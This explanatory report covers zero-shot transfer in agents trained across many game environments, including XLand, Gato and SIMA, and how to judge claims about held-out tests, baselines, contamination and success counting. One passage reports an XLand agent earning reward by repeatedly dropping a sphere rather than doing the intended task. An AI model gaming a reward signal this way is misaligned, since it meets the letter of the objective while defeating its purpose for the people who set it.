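# Zero-shot task transfer in agents trained across many environments: what the held-out tests of XLand, Gato, SIMA and their successors show

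## The agents and how they are given a task

A multi-environment agent is a neural network that acts in many games, simulators or automatically generated worlds with one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers hope that this broad training will carry over to worlds and instructions the agent has never met. If it does so without further training or practice, this is called zero-shot transfer. Earlier game-playing agents were usually trained on one game each. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) gives the example of AlphaZero, which beat world-champion programs at chess, shogi and Go but had to learn each game from scratch.

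The four main systems in this report, XLand, Gato, SIMA and SIMA 2, all come from the same company (now Google DeepMind). They differ in their inputs, their training, and how a person gives them a task. The last difference matters because nobody can test an agent on a new task without a way of stating the task to it.

### Observations, actions and rewards

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple game in which a single player scores whenever it is near a purple sphere. At each step the agent receives an observation, here a picture of the world from the player's position and a reading of the force on anything the player is holding. It responds with an action, such as moving forward or picking something up. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in all four systems it is a neural network.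 The reward is the score, which is 1 for each step at which the player is near the sphere and 0 otherwise.

Even this game can be a different problem depending on where the sphere starts. If it starts beside the player, the player only has to stand still. If it starts out of sight, the player has to search for it and remember where it has already looked. If it starts on a slope, it rolls away and the player has to intercept it.

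One way to get a good policy is reinforcement learning. The agent plays, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. In XLand the quantity to maximise is

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is 900 steps (two minutes of play) and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The reward is not part of the observation. It shapes the weights during training, but in a test the agent has only the picture, the force reading and its goal to go on.

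The other way is behaviour cloning, which needs no reward. Researchers record somebody playing well and train the network to predict, from what was on the screen, what the player did next. For the purple sphere, the recordings would show people finding spheres and walking up to them. The network learns only what the recordings show, and it gets no signal during training about whether a copied action achieved anything. Researchers may have good practical reasons to accept these limits. Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, used commercial video games. Each running copy needs a graphics processor, so they could not run the hundreds or thousands of copies that reinforcement learning often uses. Commercial games also have no built-in way to report that a player has carried out an arbitrary instruction, so the reward is undefined.

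### The four systems

XLand (2021) is a system for building worlds, though people also use the name for the agents that Stooke and colleagues trained there. Software assembles each 3D world from floor tiles and ramps, then scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs over it. Making worlds or goals automatically from rules and random choices is called procedural generation. The agent receives a first-person colour image, a force reading and its goal. It can move, carry objects and use a gadget that freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or another player for three. It learned by reinforcement learning, with no human play to copy, and each agent in the final generation played roughly 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds.

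Gato (2022) is a single network with about 1.2 billion weights. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, converted everything it handles into tokens, the small units in which language models process text. Words became tokens, and so did patches of images, button presses and the joint movements of a robot arm. The network receives one long sequence of these and predicts the next text or action token; when it predicts an action, the game or the robot carries the action out. Training covered 604 tasks, including Atari games, navigation in 3D mazes and stacking blocks with a real arm, alongside ordinary text and captioned images. For the simulated tasks, the recordings came from specialists, agents that each learned one environment or domain by reinforcement learning. Gato is therefore a behaviour-cloning agent that copies other software. (The same architecture has other uses: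 *A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control* (2023) describes a version that predicts how an environment will respond to an action, so that a planner can choose among actions.)

SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent, 2024) receives the image on the screen and a written instruction, and it outputs key presses and mouse movements. It has no access to the game's internal state, and the game keeps running while the network computes. Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024) reports that SIMA's portfolio includes nine commercial games and four research environments. SIMA learned by behaviour cloning from recordings of people playing. In some recordings, one player gave instructions and another carried them out. In others, a player roamed freely, then watched the recording and wrote down instructions that would have led to those actions.

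*SIMA 2* (2025), from Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, keeps the same kind of controls but builds the agent very differently. It starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, a general-purpose Google model that could already handle text and images before it was trained on any of this gameplay. The model receives video frames and writes text that software converts into mouse actions and presses on 96 keys. Most of its gameplay data came from people playing seven commercial games and three research environments. The team added a smaller set of "bridge" examples, in which a larger Gemini model had supplied reasoning and dialogue to go with the play. They also kept ordinary non-game data in training so that the model would not lose its older abilities. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks whose success software could check.

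### Four ways of stating a task

An XLand goal is a logical formula. Its building blocks are relations that are true or false at any given moment: one thing is near another, or on it, or a player sees or holds something. "And", "or" and "not" join them together. One of the examples in Stooke and colleagues comes out roughly as

$$\big(\text{hold purple sphere} \wedge \text{near yellow sphere}\big) \vee \big(\text{near yellow sphere} \wedge \text{see opponent} \wedge \neg\,\text{opponent holds yellow sphere}\big),$$

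and the player earns reward at every step at which the whole formula is true. Hide and seek needs just one relation per player: the seeker's goal is to see the opponent, the hider's is that the opponent should not see it. With about 200 relations to draw on, and up to three alternatives of three relations each, there are more than $10^{18}$ distinct goals. DeepMind described the goal to the public as a text description, which is a little misleading. The agent receives an encoding of the formula and never has to interpret English.

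The formula's great advantage is that software can check it exactly at every step, but its vocabulary is fixed. XLand has no relation for chopping or building, and its movable objects come only in black, purple and yellow, so a formula cannot specify a green cube. The formula also refers only to the present state of the world, so it cannot directly require that one thing happen after another, or that something happen gently.

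Gato's format is a demonstration. Many of its tasks involve the same body with the same observations and controls, so the network may need a hint about which one is wanted. Reed and colleagues supplied it by placing a recording of the task in the network's context, the stretch of recent tokens on which it bases its next prediction. During training, a quarter of the sequences began with a piece of another episode of the same task, half of the time taken from the end of that episode, where the outcome is often visible. In tests of control tasks, the default was to begin with a successful demonstration. (Some of Gato's environments, such as the grid world BabyAI, contain written instructions as well.)

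A demonstration can convey a movement that would be tedious to describe in words. But somebody or something must do the task first to produce one, and the demonstration doesn't show which of its features matter. A recording of a robot putting a red block on a blue one fits both "red on blue" and "any block on any other". Demonstrations can also be too long for an agent's context. Gato's context holds 1,024 tokens, and a single episode can run to many more. Reed and colleagues would ideally have taught Gato new tasks by demonstration alone, but they found that the context could not hold enough of a demonstration to be informative, so they retrained the weights instead.

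SIMA took short English instructions, such as "turn left", "climb the ladder" or "open the map". People wrote them freely, without a fixed list of commands, so they could refer to anything a player might notice on the screen, including things no program can verify. Abi Raad and colleagues mention "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot", which a human judge would have to assess from the video. SIMA trained mostly on instructions that took less than about 10 seconds to carry out, and requests like "Find resources and build a camp" were an ambition for later versions. A user could still reach a longer goal by giving one small instruction after another. SIMA learned language from scratch, so it could use only the words in the annotated gameplay. It could not reply or take a picture as an instruction.

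SIMA 2 removes most of these restrictions, because instructions now pass through a model that already handles ordinary language. A user can hold a conversation with it, write in French or Mandarin, send emoji, or draw on a screenshot. The agent can ask what an ambiguous request means. It can also write out its reasoning before acting. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it first worked out in text that this meant the red one. This freedom makes success harder to define. In one example from *SIMA 2*, the instruction included a sketch of a tree and asked the agent to find such an object and interact with it "in an appropriate way". The agent chopped a tree down, which is reasonable in a survival game, but there is no formula for checking whether an action is "appropriate". The agent also can't keep track of a conversation indefinitely. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* announcement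 (2025) lists its short memory as a limitation, accepted so that it can respond quickly enough to play.

### Why breadth might lead to transfer

DeepMind attributed the narrowness of earlier agents to a shortage of training data, counting each task as one data point. An agent trained on one game can succeed with habits that suit only that game. An agent trained on hundreds of thousands of games should do better with habits that are useful in nearly all of them, such as searching systematically or trying things until the goal is met.

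Stooke and colleagues wanted their space of tasks to be vast and also smooth, meaning that a small change to a world or a goal should change the challenge only slightly. An unseen task would then usually have close neighbours among the trained ones. They proved a version of this smoothness for games. They defined the distance between two goals as the share of possible situations (combinations of true and false relations) in which one goal gives reward and the other does not, and the distance between two games as the average of this over the players. The share of situations in which nobody scores never differs between two games by more than that distance. Whether a network that plays one game well will also play its neighbours well still has to be tested, because the proof covers only the games themselves.

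Reed and colleagues made a more modest argument for Gato. They hypothesised that an agent capable of a large number of tasks could learn still more from a little extra data, so they hoped for efficient retraining as much as for zero-shot success. They also cautioned against expecting any agent to excel at tasks far outside its training.

The reasoning behind SIMA came from language models, where training on very broad data had worked better than anything else. Abi Raad and colleagues also pointed to the shared interface. Every game in the portfolio shows a 3D world on a screen and takes a keyboard and mouse, so walking towards an object is much the same skill in all of them, and a new game needs no new controls. Gato has less of this common ground because it produces button presses for some tasks and joint torques for others. SIMA 2 adds whatever Gemini learned before any gameplay. Google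 DeepMind gives the example of carrying over the idea of "mining" from one game to "harvesting" in another. This is a plausible route to transfer, but it makes it harder to say what was new to the agent.

### Zero-shot, in-context adaptation and fine-tuning

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team added hidden rules to XLand to train AdA (Adaptive Agent). For example, a tester might put an agent into a new world with the familiar goal of being near a purple sphere, when the world doesn't contain one. A purple sphere will appear only if somebody brings a yellow sphere close to a black cube, and the agent isn't told this rule.

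A zero-shot test scores the agent's first attempt, with its weights fixed and no earlier practice in that world. The agent might find this task's rule by chance but cannot know it in advance, so a poor first attempt is weak evidence that the agent is poor. The Adaptive Agents Team argue more generally that for any agent of limited ability, there will be tasks it cannot solve zero-shot but could solve by learning quickly from feedback.

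In-context adaptation is improvement during a test from what the agent sees or tries, without any change to its weights. AdA gets a series of trials lasting 10 to 40 seconds each. The world resets after every trial, but the agent's memory resets only when the series ends, so an agent that discovers the rule on its first trial can go straight for the yellow sphere on its second.

The boundary between zero-shot performance and in-context adaptation is not perfectly clear. An attempt in the original XLand lasts two minutes, long enough to try several things, so a zero-shot score may include some adaptation during the attempt. *Human-Timescale Adaptation* uses the phrase "zero-shot prompting" for showing AdA a first-person recording of the task beforehand. The recording gives the agent help that a first attempt normally lacks, so any gain from it belongs under in-context adaptation.

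Fine-tuning means training the agent further on the new task, which changes its weights. The tester might let the agent practise making purple spheres for reward, or have it copy recordings of people doing so. Fine-tuning can also happen without human involvement, as when SIMA 2 practises in an unfamiliar game, a Gemini model scores its attempts, and the agent then trains on them. Stooke and colleagues fine-tuned their agents for 100 million steps, which took about 30 minutes of computing but, at 900 steps to a two-minute game, amounts to around five months of continuous play. An agent that found the purple sphere after that much practice would have shown that it can learn the task, but the tester would need a different world to test it zero-shot.

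## How to check a claim of zero-shot transfer

How different that other world has to be depends on the claim. "Zero-shot" can describe an agent that finds a purple sphere from an unfamiliar corner of a room or one that plays a whole game it has never seen. To check the claim, a reader has to work out how new the test was, what stayed the same, what to compare the score with, and how the testers counted successes. The worked examples below concern an invented agent that trained on ten survival games and whose developers say it can play an eleventh.

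### Step 1: Place the test by how new it was

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the problem in a way that leaves its difficulty open. They treat a game as a collection of versions, each with its own context $c$, such as the random seed that generates a level. Researchers choose some contexts for training and others for testing, and want a policy $\pi$ that maximises

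$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_{\text{test}}}\left[R(\pi,c)\right],$$

its average reward over the test contexts, with no training in them. The training and test contexts can differ by a little or a lot, and both cases satisfy the definition.

The smallest change is a new starting state, with the same game and task but the player or the objects somewhere else, and even this is worth requiring. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks and keystrokes from a leading model's successful attempts at two tests of computer use, then had a script replay them without any image of the screen. The script succeeded on 71.1% of the tasks in one test, compared with 70.6% for the model, and on 41.5% in the other, compared with 32.7% for the model. On a third test, where the data, appearance and starting screens varied, the script succeeded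 on only 6.9%.

A new starting position can amount to a new task, as when the purple sphere begins on a slope instead of beside the player. To identify such cases, a reader can use the criterion in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025), which classifies a change as behavioural if an expert would have to act differently, whether or not the camera image changes.

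The next kind of test is a new task in a known game, where the agent has trained in the game but never on this instruction or goal. It is hard to judge whether a task is new when the training data contains many examples of it but no label. Suppose nobody who recorded the training games ever received the instruction "fill the bucket", but dozens of players filled one on their way to water some crops. Only the instruction would be new. Combinations are also hard to judge. If the agent has made stone axes and iron pickaxes, making an iron axe is what Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation, because the material and the tool are both familiar and only the pairing is new. Building a ten-storey tower after training on towers of up to five storeys is extrapolation.

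A new world or goal from the same generator is often a weaker test of transfer than it sounds. In Procgen, a set of procedurally generated arcade games, agents usually train on 200 levels of a game and are tested on its full range of levels. Kirk and colleagues consider the test weak if the agent instead trains on the full range minus a few held-out seeds, because success then shows little more than that the agent hasn't memorised particular levels. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, counts success on unseen levels as "local generalisation", the handling of new examples from a known distribution. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that language models trained by reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training questions did almost as well on its test questions as models trained directly on the test questions, so being unseen made the questions hardly any harder.

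In the borderline case, the same generator makes the training and test worlds, but something is left out of the training worlds. For example, if only the test worlds contain ramps, the agent meets ramps for the first time during the test. Testers can arrange this only if the generator has a separate setting for ramps, rather than a single random seed that decides everything.

The eleventh survival game is a new game in a genre the agent knows, with its own visuals, menus and rules. A sequel is harder to classify, because it may have a new map and new art but nearly the same rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of AI reasoning, faced a similar problem when designing its own games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives its rule of thumb that two games are probably too alike if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions put together. Hardly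 anyone could write such programs for a commercial game, but one can check how much of the old game's strategy guide still applies to the sequel.

A new game of an unfamiliar kind is the furthest from training. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "novel game" for environments whose rules, object properties or aims are hidden or changing, so the player has to discover them by playing. Genres overlap, though. A kart-racing game looks unfamiliar to an agent trained on survival games, but two of the agent's ten training games let players drive.

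Chollet also separates what is new to the system from what is new to its developers. If the developers had already played the eleventh game and written hints for it into the agent's prompt, they did some of the generalising. Such help can greatly affect the score. *ARC-AGI-3* describes software aids that researchers had built around a few public games. The aids raised a model's score from zero to nearly full marks in one game outside that set, but left it at zero in another.

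### Step 2: Find what stayed the same and what the agent already knew

A held-out game has a new map, but the player probably still moves with the W, A, S and D keys, sees the world from behind the character's shoulder, opens a bag with one key and turns wood into tools at a workbench. An agent can make a lot of progress by reusing what it learned about these features in other games. This transfer is real and useful, but it takes less than working out an unfamiliar game. Testers can measure how much one shared feature contributes by changing only that feature, for instance by swapping two keys and telling the agent about the swap.

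Contamination, where knowledge of a supposedly unseen environment reaches the agent through pretraining, is harder to detect. It matters most for agents built on general-purpose models, which have been trained on much of the web, including game wikis and walkthroughs. Such an agent may never have played the held-out game but still have read that "the iron is in the caves north of the lake". That gives away part of the test, whereas knowing that axes fell trees is ordinary background knowledge.

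Many cases fall in between. *lmgame-Bench* (2025), which tests language models on well-known games, lets a model playing Super Mario Bros. know that a brick with a question mark can hold a mushroom, but counts memory of which scenes come later in the level as contamination. The researchers checked for such memory by shuffling frames from a level and asking each model to put them in order. A few models did moderately well, but they weren't noticeably better at playing the game. For the courtroom game Ace Attorney, the researchers compared the models' output with transcripts that fans had posted online. Closer matches were associated with higher scores, but the association disappeared once the researchers masked names and paraphrased the text.

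Testers can also quiz a model about the game. In *FlashAdventure* (2025), a test built on old adventure games, GPT-4o showed signs of contamination or invention on 3 of 10 such questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on none, yet Claude played better. In one case GPT-4o showed that it knew something about a game's content but then failed to take the corresponding action. A quiz can therefore show that a model knows about a game, but not whether that knowledge helped it play.

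One partial remedy is to test on a recently released game, because a model whose pretraining data ends before the release can't have been trained on a walkthrough. Old, popular games are the worst choice, and one of SIMA 2's held-out environments is a version of Minecraft. The protection weakens as testers reuse a game on newer models. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own results, since two of the models it tested came out after the games became public. The researchers hid the games' names, but a model might still recognise a game from how it looks or responds. *VideoGameBench* (2025) keeps some of its commercial games secret, which stops developers from preparing for them, but models may still have been trained on walkthroughs already online.

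Another check is to change the rules. In one of the text games in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and hard work doesn't, so strategies from ordinary games don't work. But background knowledge then misleads the agent, so a low score may reflect old habits as much as slow learning.

Games built for a test have no existing walkthroughs, but a model can still know their genre. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) built twelve new games for *OmniGameArena* and showed a model screenshots of them. The model recognised none by name but could describe the mechanics of half. This needn't mean the games had leaked into its training data, since anyone who has seen a platform game can guess what a gap in the floor does. For two of the three existing test suites the team checked, the model could name every game and describe its mechanics.

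The ARC Prize Foundation went further by leaving out letters, numbers and recognisable objects, keeping 110 of its 135 games private, and making the private games deliberately unlike the public ones. It had reason to be careful, because Gemini 3 had used an earlier test's number code for colours while solving puzzles in the style of that test, though the code was not in the prompt. However, such abstract games differ greatly from the 3D games in which many multi-environment agents train. A poor result on them may therefore be weak evidence of how an agent trained on ten survival games would do in an eleventh.

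### Step 3: Choose the yardstick

Suppose the score in the eleventh game is the value of goods delivered in half an hour, and the agent gets 280. Nobody can judge that number alone. The usual treatment is to convert it to a normalised score:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{\text{reference}-\text{floor}}$$

The floor is normally random play, which here earns 100, because a character that blunders about still picks up a few things. The agent is 180 above the floor. Whether that is good depends entirely on the reference:

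| Reference | Its raw score | The agent's normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained from scratch in this game for ten hours | 190 | 2.00 |
| Specialist trained only on recordings of this game | 340 | 0.75 |
| Novice human, first half hour | 400 | 0.60 |
| Expert players who made the recordings | 700 | 0.30 |
| Human with hundreds of hours' experience | 1,900 | 0.10 |

A press release could truthfully say "twice the score of an agent trained on the game" and a critic could just as truthfully say "a tenth of human level". (The press release would have to mean twice the gain over random play, since 280 isn't twice 190.)

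Each reference suits a different question. Random play shows whether the agent is doing anything useful at all. In *lmgame-Bench*, 40% of the runs by models without software aids failed to beat random play. An agent trained from scratch shows how much practice the transfer replaces, but only if the testers state how much practice that agent had. The specialist in the table learned from the recordings that the testers withheld from the generalist, so a score of 0.75 means training on other games achieved three-quarters of what direct training would have. If the generalist had also trained on the game, the same comparison would show whether sharing one network among many games helps or hurts. The experts who made the recordings are the natural reference for behaviour cloning, because the agent learned by copying people like them.

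The closest human equivalent to a zero-shot agent is a novice, since both are playing the game for the first time. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 people for *AI GameStore* and gave each person a single two-minute attempt at each of ten games. Novices also bring prior experience, since most have played similar games.

"Human level" is close to meaningless unless the human baseline is specified. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, put the world records for 58 Atari games on the usual scale, where random play is 0 and the customary human baseline is 1. The median record was 44. One well-known learning method had a median of about 2 on this scale, twice "human level", but 0.04 when the world records replaced the customary baseline.

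The choice of floor can also mislead. *AI GameStore* divides the raw score by the human median without first subtracting the random-play score. On that scale, the invented agent would get 0.70 against the novice, and random play would get 0.25. Dividing by the random score alone is worse, because the result becomes huge when random play earns almost nothing. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) gives the example of Freeway, where this method turns raw scores between 10 and 20 into thousands.

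Reference scores also become outdated when testers change a game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) normalises scores on altered Atari games with human scores from the originals, but acknowledges that the correct method would be to retest people on the altered games. Sometimes no outside reference exists, as with XLand, where Stooke and colleagues normalised scores against their own trained agents.

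Averages over several games also need checking, because one high score can raise the mean. An agent that scores 0.1 in nine games and 9.1 in a tenth has a mean of 1 but a median of 0.1. Kirk and colleagues also discuss the generalisation gap, which is the agent's score in training environments minus its score in test environments. A small gap is reassuring only if both scores are good, because random play usually has a gap of about zero.

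### Step 4: Check how the testers counted successes

In games where the agent rarely dies, the score grows with the time allowed. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that some Atari researchers stopped play after 5 minutes and others after 30, which can make scores differ sixfold with no difference in skill. Game time can also differ from real time when the agent is slow. In *AI GameStore*, people and models both had two minutes of game time, but the game paused every second while a model chose its next moves, and the models took 12 to 18 times as long as people in real time.

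A person or a program then has to judge whether each attempt succeeded. D'Oro and colleagues recommend checking the software's internal state, which is reliable but rarely possible in commercial games. A checking script can also be too rigid. For *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two researchers reviewed attempts at computer tasks that a benchmark's scripts had marked as failures. One found 37 that had succeeded, and the other found 35. In one of these attempts, the agent had switched a browser to Korean by typing commands instead of using the menus. The reviewers agreed on 34 successes, so human judgement wasn't perfectly consistent either.

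Models that judge recordings are cheaper than people and can be about as good on average. *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of phone agents, reports 89% agreement between a model judge and human annotators on whether an attempt succeeded. The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a model that judged clips of a robot arm passed 26.1% of the failures. Suppose such a judge assessed an agent that truly succeeds in 10% of attempts, and recognised every success. The measured rate would be

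$$0.10+0.90\times0.261\approx0.33,$$

more than three times the truth. Better instructions brought the false passes down to zero on those clips, but the judge then recognised only 68.8% of the real successes, so an agent with a true rate of 60% would appear to have 41%. It's worth asking how many attempts the developers used to validate the judge. The same paper describes a success detector calibrated on sixteen episodes, which went on to report 699 successes and was wrong about 91% of them. (Such errors do further damage when the judge also supplies the reward for training.)

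The number of attempts also matters. Some testers count a task as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeds, a measure called pass@k. An agent with a 20% chance on each attempt will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts with probability $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%. Pass@k makes sense for writing code, where a programmer can run ten drafts and keep the one that works. D'Oro and colleagues argue that it makes little sense for an agent whose failed attempts have consequences. It also can't support a claim about first attempts when $k$ is greater than 1.

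Finally, small tests leave a lot to luck. Say the invented agent succeeds in 8 of 25 attempts, an observed rate $\hat p$ of 32%. The Wilson interval collects every true rate $p$ that is reasonably compatible with this result, meaning that the observed rate lies within $z$ standard errors of it:

$$|\hat p-p|\le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Solving for $p$ gives

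$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}=0.344\pm0.172.$$

If an agent succeeds in 8 of 25 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 17% to 52%. A second agent with 12 successes in 25 would have an interval from 30% to 67%, so these results wouldn't be enough to tell which agent is better. With 80 successes in 250 attempts, the first agent's interval would narrow to between 27% and 38%.

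The more familiar formula, $\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, does badly on small tests, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. It does worst when an agent fails or succeeds on nearly every attempt. If an agent fails ten times out of ten, the formula gives an interval of zero width, wrongly implying that success is impossible. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0% to 28%, and *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) tabulates the interval for every possible result out of ten. In the comparisons in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the Wilson interval was one of the two best methods for pass-or-fail results.

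Even the Wilson interval assumes that the attempts are independent. D'Oro and colleagues warn that tasks in the same application share skills, so an agent tends to succeed or fail at them together. If the 25 attempts were five attempts at each of five tasks, and all eight successes came from two of those tasks, the tester would have learned a good deal about those five tasks. But the evidence about tasks in general would be closer to two successes in five, which gives an interval from 12% to 77%. Likewise, if the eleventh game is the only new one the agent has played, further attempts at it will narrow the estimate for that game but show almost nothing about how the agent would do in a twelfth.

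## New worlds and goals from one generator: XLand and AdA

XLand's test tasks came from the same software as its training tasks. The agents had already trained with the same controls, physics and kinds of object, but not on the particular worlds and games in the test. Stooke and colleagues also designed 42 test games by hand, including some that their generator would almost never have produced.

### How XLand builds a task

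An XLand task combines a world, a game and co-players. The world is the starting position: the floor plan, the objects, the players and their gadgets. The game gives each player a goal that the other players can't see. The co-players are the policies that control the other players, and they can change what the agent should do. Suppose the agent and a co-player each want to hold a purple or yellow sphere. If the co-player grabs the purple sphere and runs, the agent should go for the yellow one. If the co-player uses its gadget to remove the agent on sight, the agent should hide or remove the co-player first.

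The main test set contains 1,678 pairings of a world with a game. The agent plays each pairing with each of seven co-players, which makes 11,746 tasks. One co-player never moves, one acts at random, and the others are agents trained on simpler versions of XLand.

During training, the software discarded any new world that matched a test world and any new game that matched a test game, even if the objects had different colours. A test game about a purple cube and a black sphere ruled out the same game with a yellow cube and a purple sphere. But similar ones could remain. The agents never trained on hide and seek, for example, but they did train on games in which they had to see an opponent who was pursuing a different goal.

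### How the training tasks changed

Most XLand tasks chosen at random are too easy or too hard to teach an agent much. The software screened each task by having the current agent and a random player try it ten times each. It accepted the task only if the agent seldom scored very highly, the agent usually beat the random player, and the random player did badly. As the agent improved, the software rejected tasks that had become too easy and accepted some that had been too hard.

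Several agents were trained in parallel, each with its own thresholds for screening tasks. When one agent was clearly better than another, the software replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly changed the copy's thresholds.

Stooke and colleagues repeated this process for five generations. Each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one, which also joined the pool of co-players. To encourage exploration, agents in the first two generations earned reward for making their goal true, then for making it false again, and so on. The last three generations used the ordinary reward.

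Over the generations, the training games became more competitive and the co-players stronger. The agents had fewer ways to score and had to change more about the world before they could score. The screening produced this progression without anyone programming it. In a separate experiment, removing the screening cut agents' scores on their weaker games by about 65%.

DeepMind reports that each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million unique tasks, drawn from about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. That is roughly 850 years of play at XLand's normal speed, or an average of about 65 two-minute attempts per task. The agents could therefore practise individual tasks as well as sample many of them.

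### How XLand compares agents

Raw rewards are hard to compare because some games allow a player to score almost continuously and others only briefly. Stooke and colleagues therefore divided an agent's reward for a goal $g$ by the best that a set of reference agents could achieve:

$$\text{normalised score}(\pi, g)=\frac{\min_{\text{co-players}}\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]}{\max_{\pi'}\,\min_{\text{co-players}}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi'}]}.$$

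The numerator is the average reward of the agent's policy $\pi$ against the most difficult co-players available. The denominator is the most that any reference agent, or any mixture of them, can earn against equally difficult co-players. An agent that earns reward for 300 steps where the reference is 600 gets 0.5, while one that earns reward for 30 steps where the reference is 40 gets 0.75. A score of zero means zero reward, so random play can have a positive score.

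An average of these scores could hide complete failures, so Stooke and colleagues compared agents by percentile. The 0th percentile is an agent's worst score and the 50th is its median. They ignored scores above the median, which prevents an agent from offsetting failure in half the games with high scores in the rest. One agent counts as better than another only if it is no worse at any percentile from 0 to 50 and strictly better at one or more.

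Take two invented agents that each play eleven games. With eleven games, the six lowest scores fall exactly on these percentiles:

| Percentile | 0th | 10th | 20th | 30th | 40th | 50th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Agent B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose A scores 1.0 in each of its other five games and B scores 0.6 in each of its other five. A has the higher mean, 0.55 against 0.45, but B counts as better because it is ahead at every percentile in the table. If A raised its median to 0.6, neither agent would count as better.

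On the main test set, the best agent of the final generation had a 10th percentile score of 82% and a median score of 112%. The median can exceed 100% because the reference agents for this test stayed fixed while the new agents improved. A score of 112% means the agent did 12% better than those references, but it doesn't show how close the agent came to human or perfect play.

### Scoring in every level a human could solve

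The best-known claim about XLand is that the final agent scored reward in every evaluation level that a human could solve. This is a low bar, because an agent scores reward if its goal is true for just one of 900 steps, which lasts about an eighth of a second. In one hand-designed game, the agent has to keep a sphere from reaching the bottom of a slope without holding it. A fourth-generation agent scored reward without doing what a person would call solving the task. It repeatedly lifted the sphere and dropped it, scoring during each brief fall. The fifth-generation agent did solve it, by throwing the sphere up the slope and often pinning it against a wall with its body, so that it scored for the rest of the game.

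The test results also show that an agent can earn reward in a task without being competent at it. After two generations, the best agent earned some reward in 91% of the test tasks, but its 10th-percentile score was only 23%. Three generations later, the share of tasks with any reward had risen four points, to 95%, while the 10th-percentile score had more than tripled.

The "human could solve" part of the claim concerns the remaining 5% of tasks. Stooke and colleagues judged all these failed tasks impossible. Nearly all required the agent to make another player hold something or stand on a particular floor, and in one case a physics bug had put an object out of reach. The judgement is plausible, since nobody can force an uncooperative player to pick up a cube, but the researchers made it after seeing which tasks the agent had failed.

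The claim also doesn't extend to the hand-designed games. The agent scored in 36 of the 42 but didn't score in the other six. In one of those six, a co-player follows the agent, and the agent has to lead it onto a particular floor. The agent never did this at first but learned to do it consistently with further training, so the task was possible.

The agent was more impressive in the better-known games. In capture the flag, where the flags are cubes, it usually took the opponent's cube and found its way home, whereas its fourth-generation predecessor often got lost on the way back. In hide and seek, it hid by running up a ramp and keeping a platform between itself and the seeker, and it followed its opponent closely when it was the seeker. It also scored in two- and three-player versions of tag, where a player must keep its opponents off every floor and can use its gadget to remove them briefly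 from the world.

Hide and seek offers some of the best evidence of transfer. Stooke and colleagues saved 13 versions of the final agent during training and had every version play every other in 1,000 worlds. Later versions were generally better at both hiding and seeking. None had trained on the game or against the other versions, so they must have learned these skills in other games. The game is still a new combination of familiar goals, however.

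Some hand-designed games used worlds that the generator could not produce. In one, a purple pyramid stood on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place and walked up it. The agent may have found this solution partly by luck. DeepMind acknowledged that many such behaviours looked accidental, though they recurred. The agent failed when it had to build several ramps, and it scored nothing in another game that required climbing with objects.

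The agent also failed when an object lay beyond a chasm, falling in and getting stuck. The training worlds never contained a pit without a way out.

### What further training added

Stooke and colleagues then trained the final agent for another 100 million steps on each of several hand-designed games. They compared it with its own zero-shot score and with an agent that had trained from scratch for the same number of steps. No game can pay more than 900, so they expressed the results as shares of that maximum:

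| Agent | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch for 100 million steps | 9% |
| Final XLand agent, zero-shot | 39% |
| Final XLand agent after fine-tuning | 77% |

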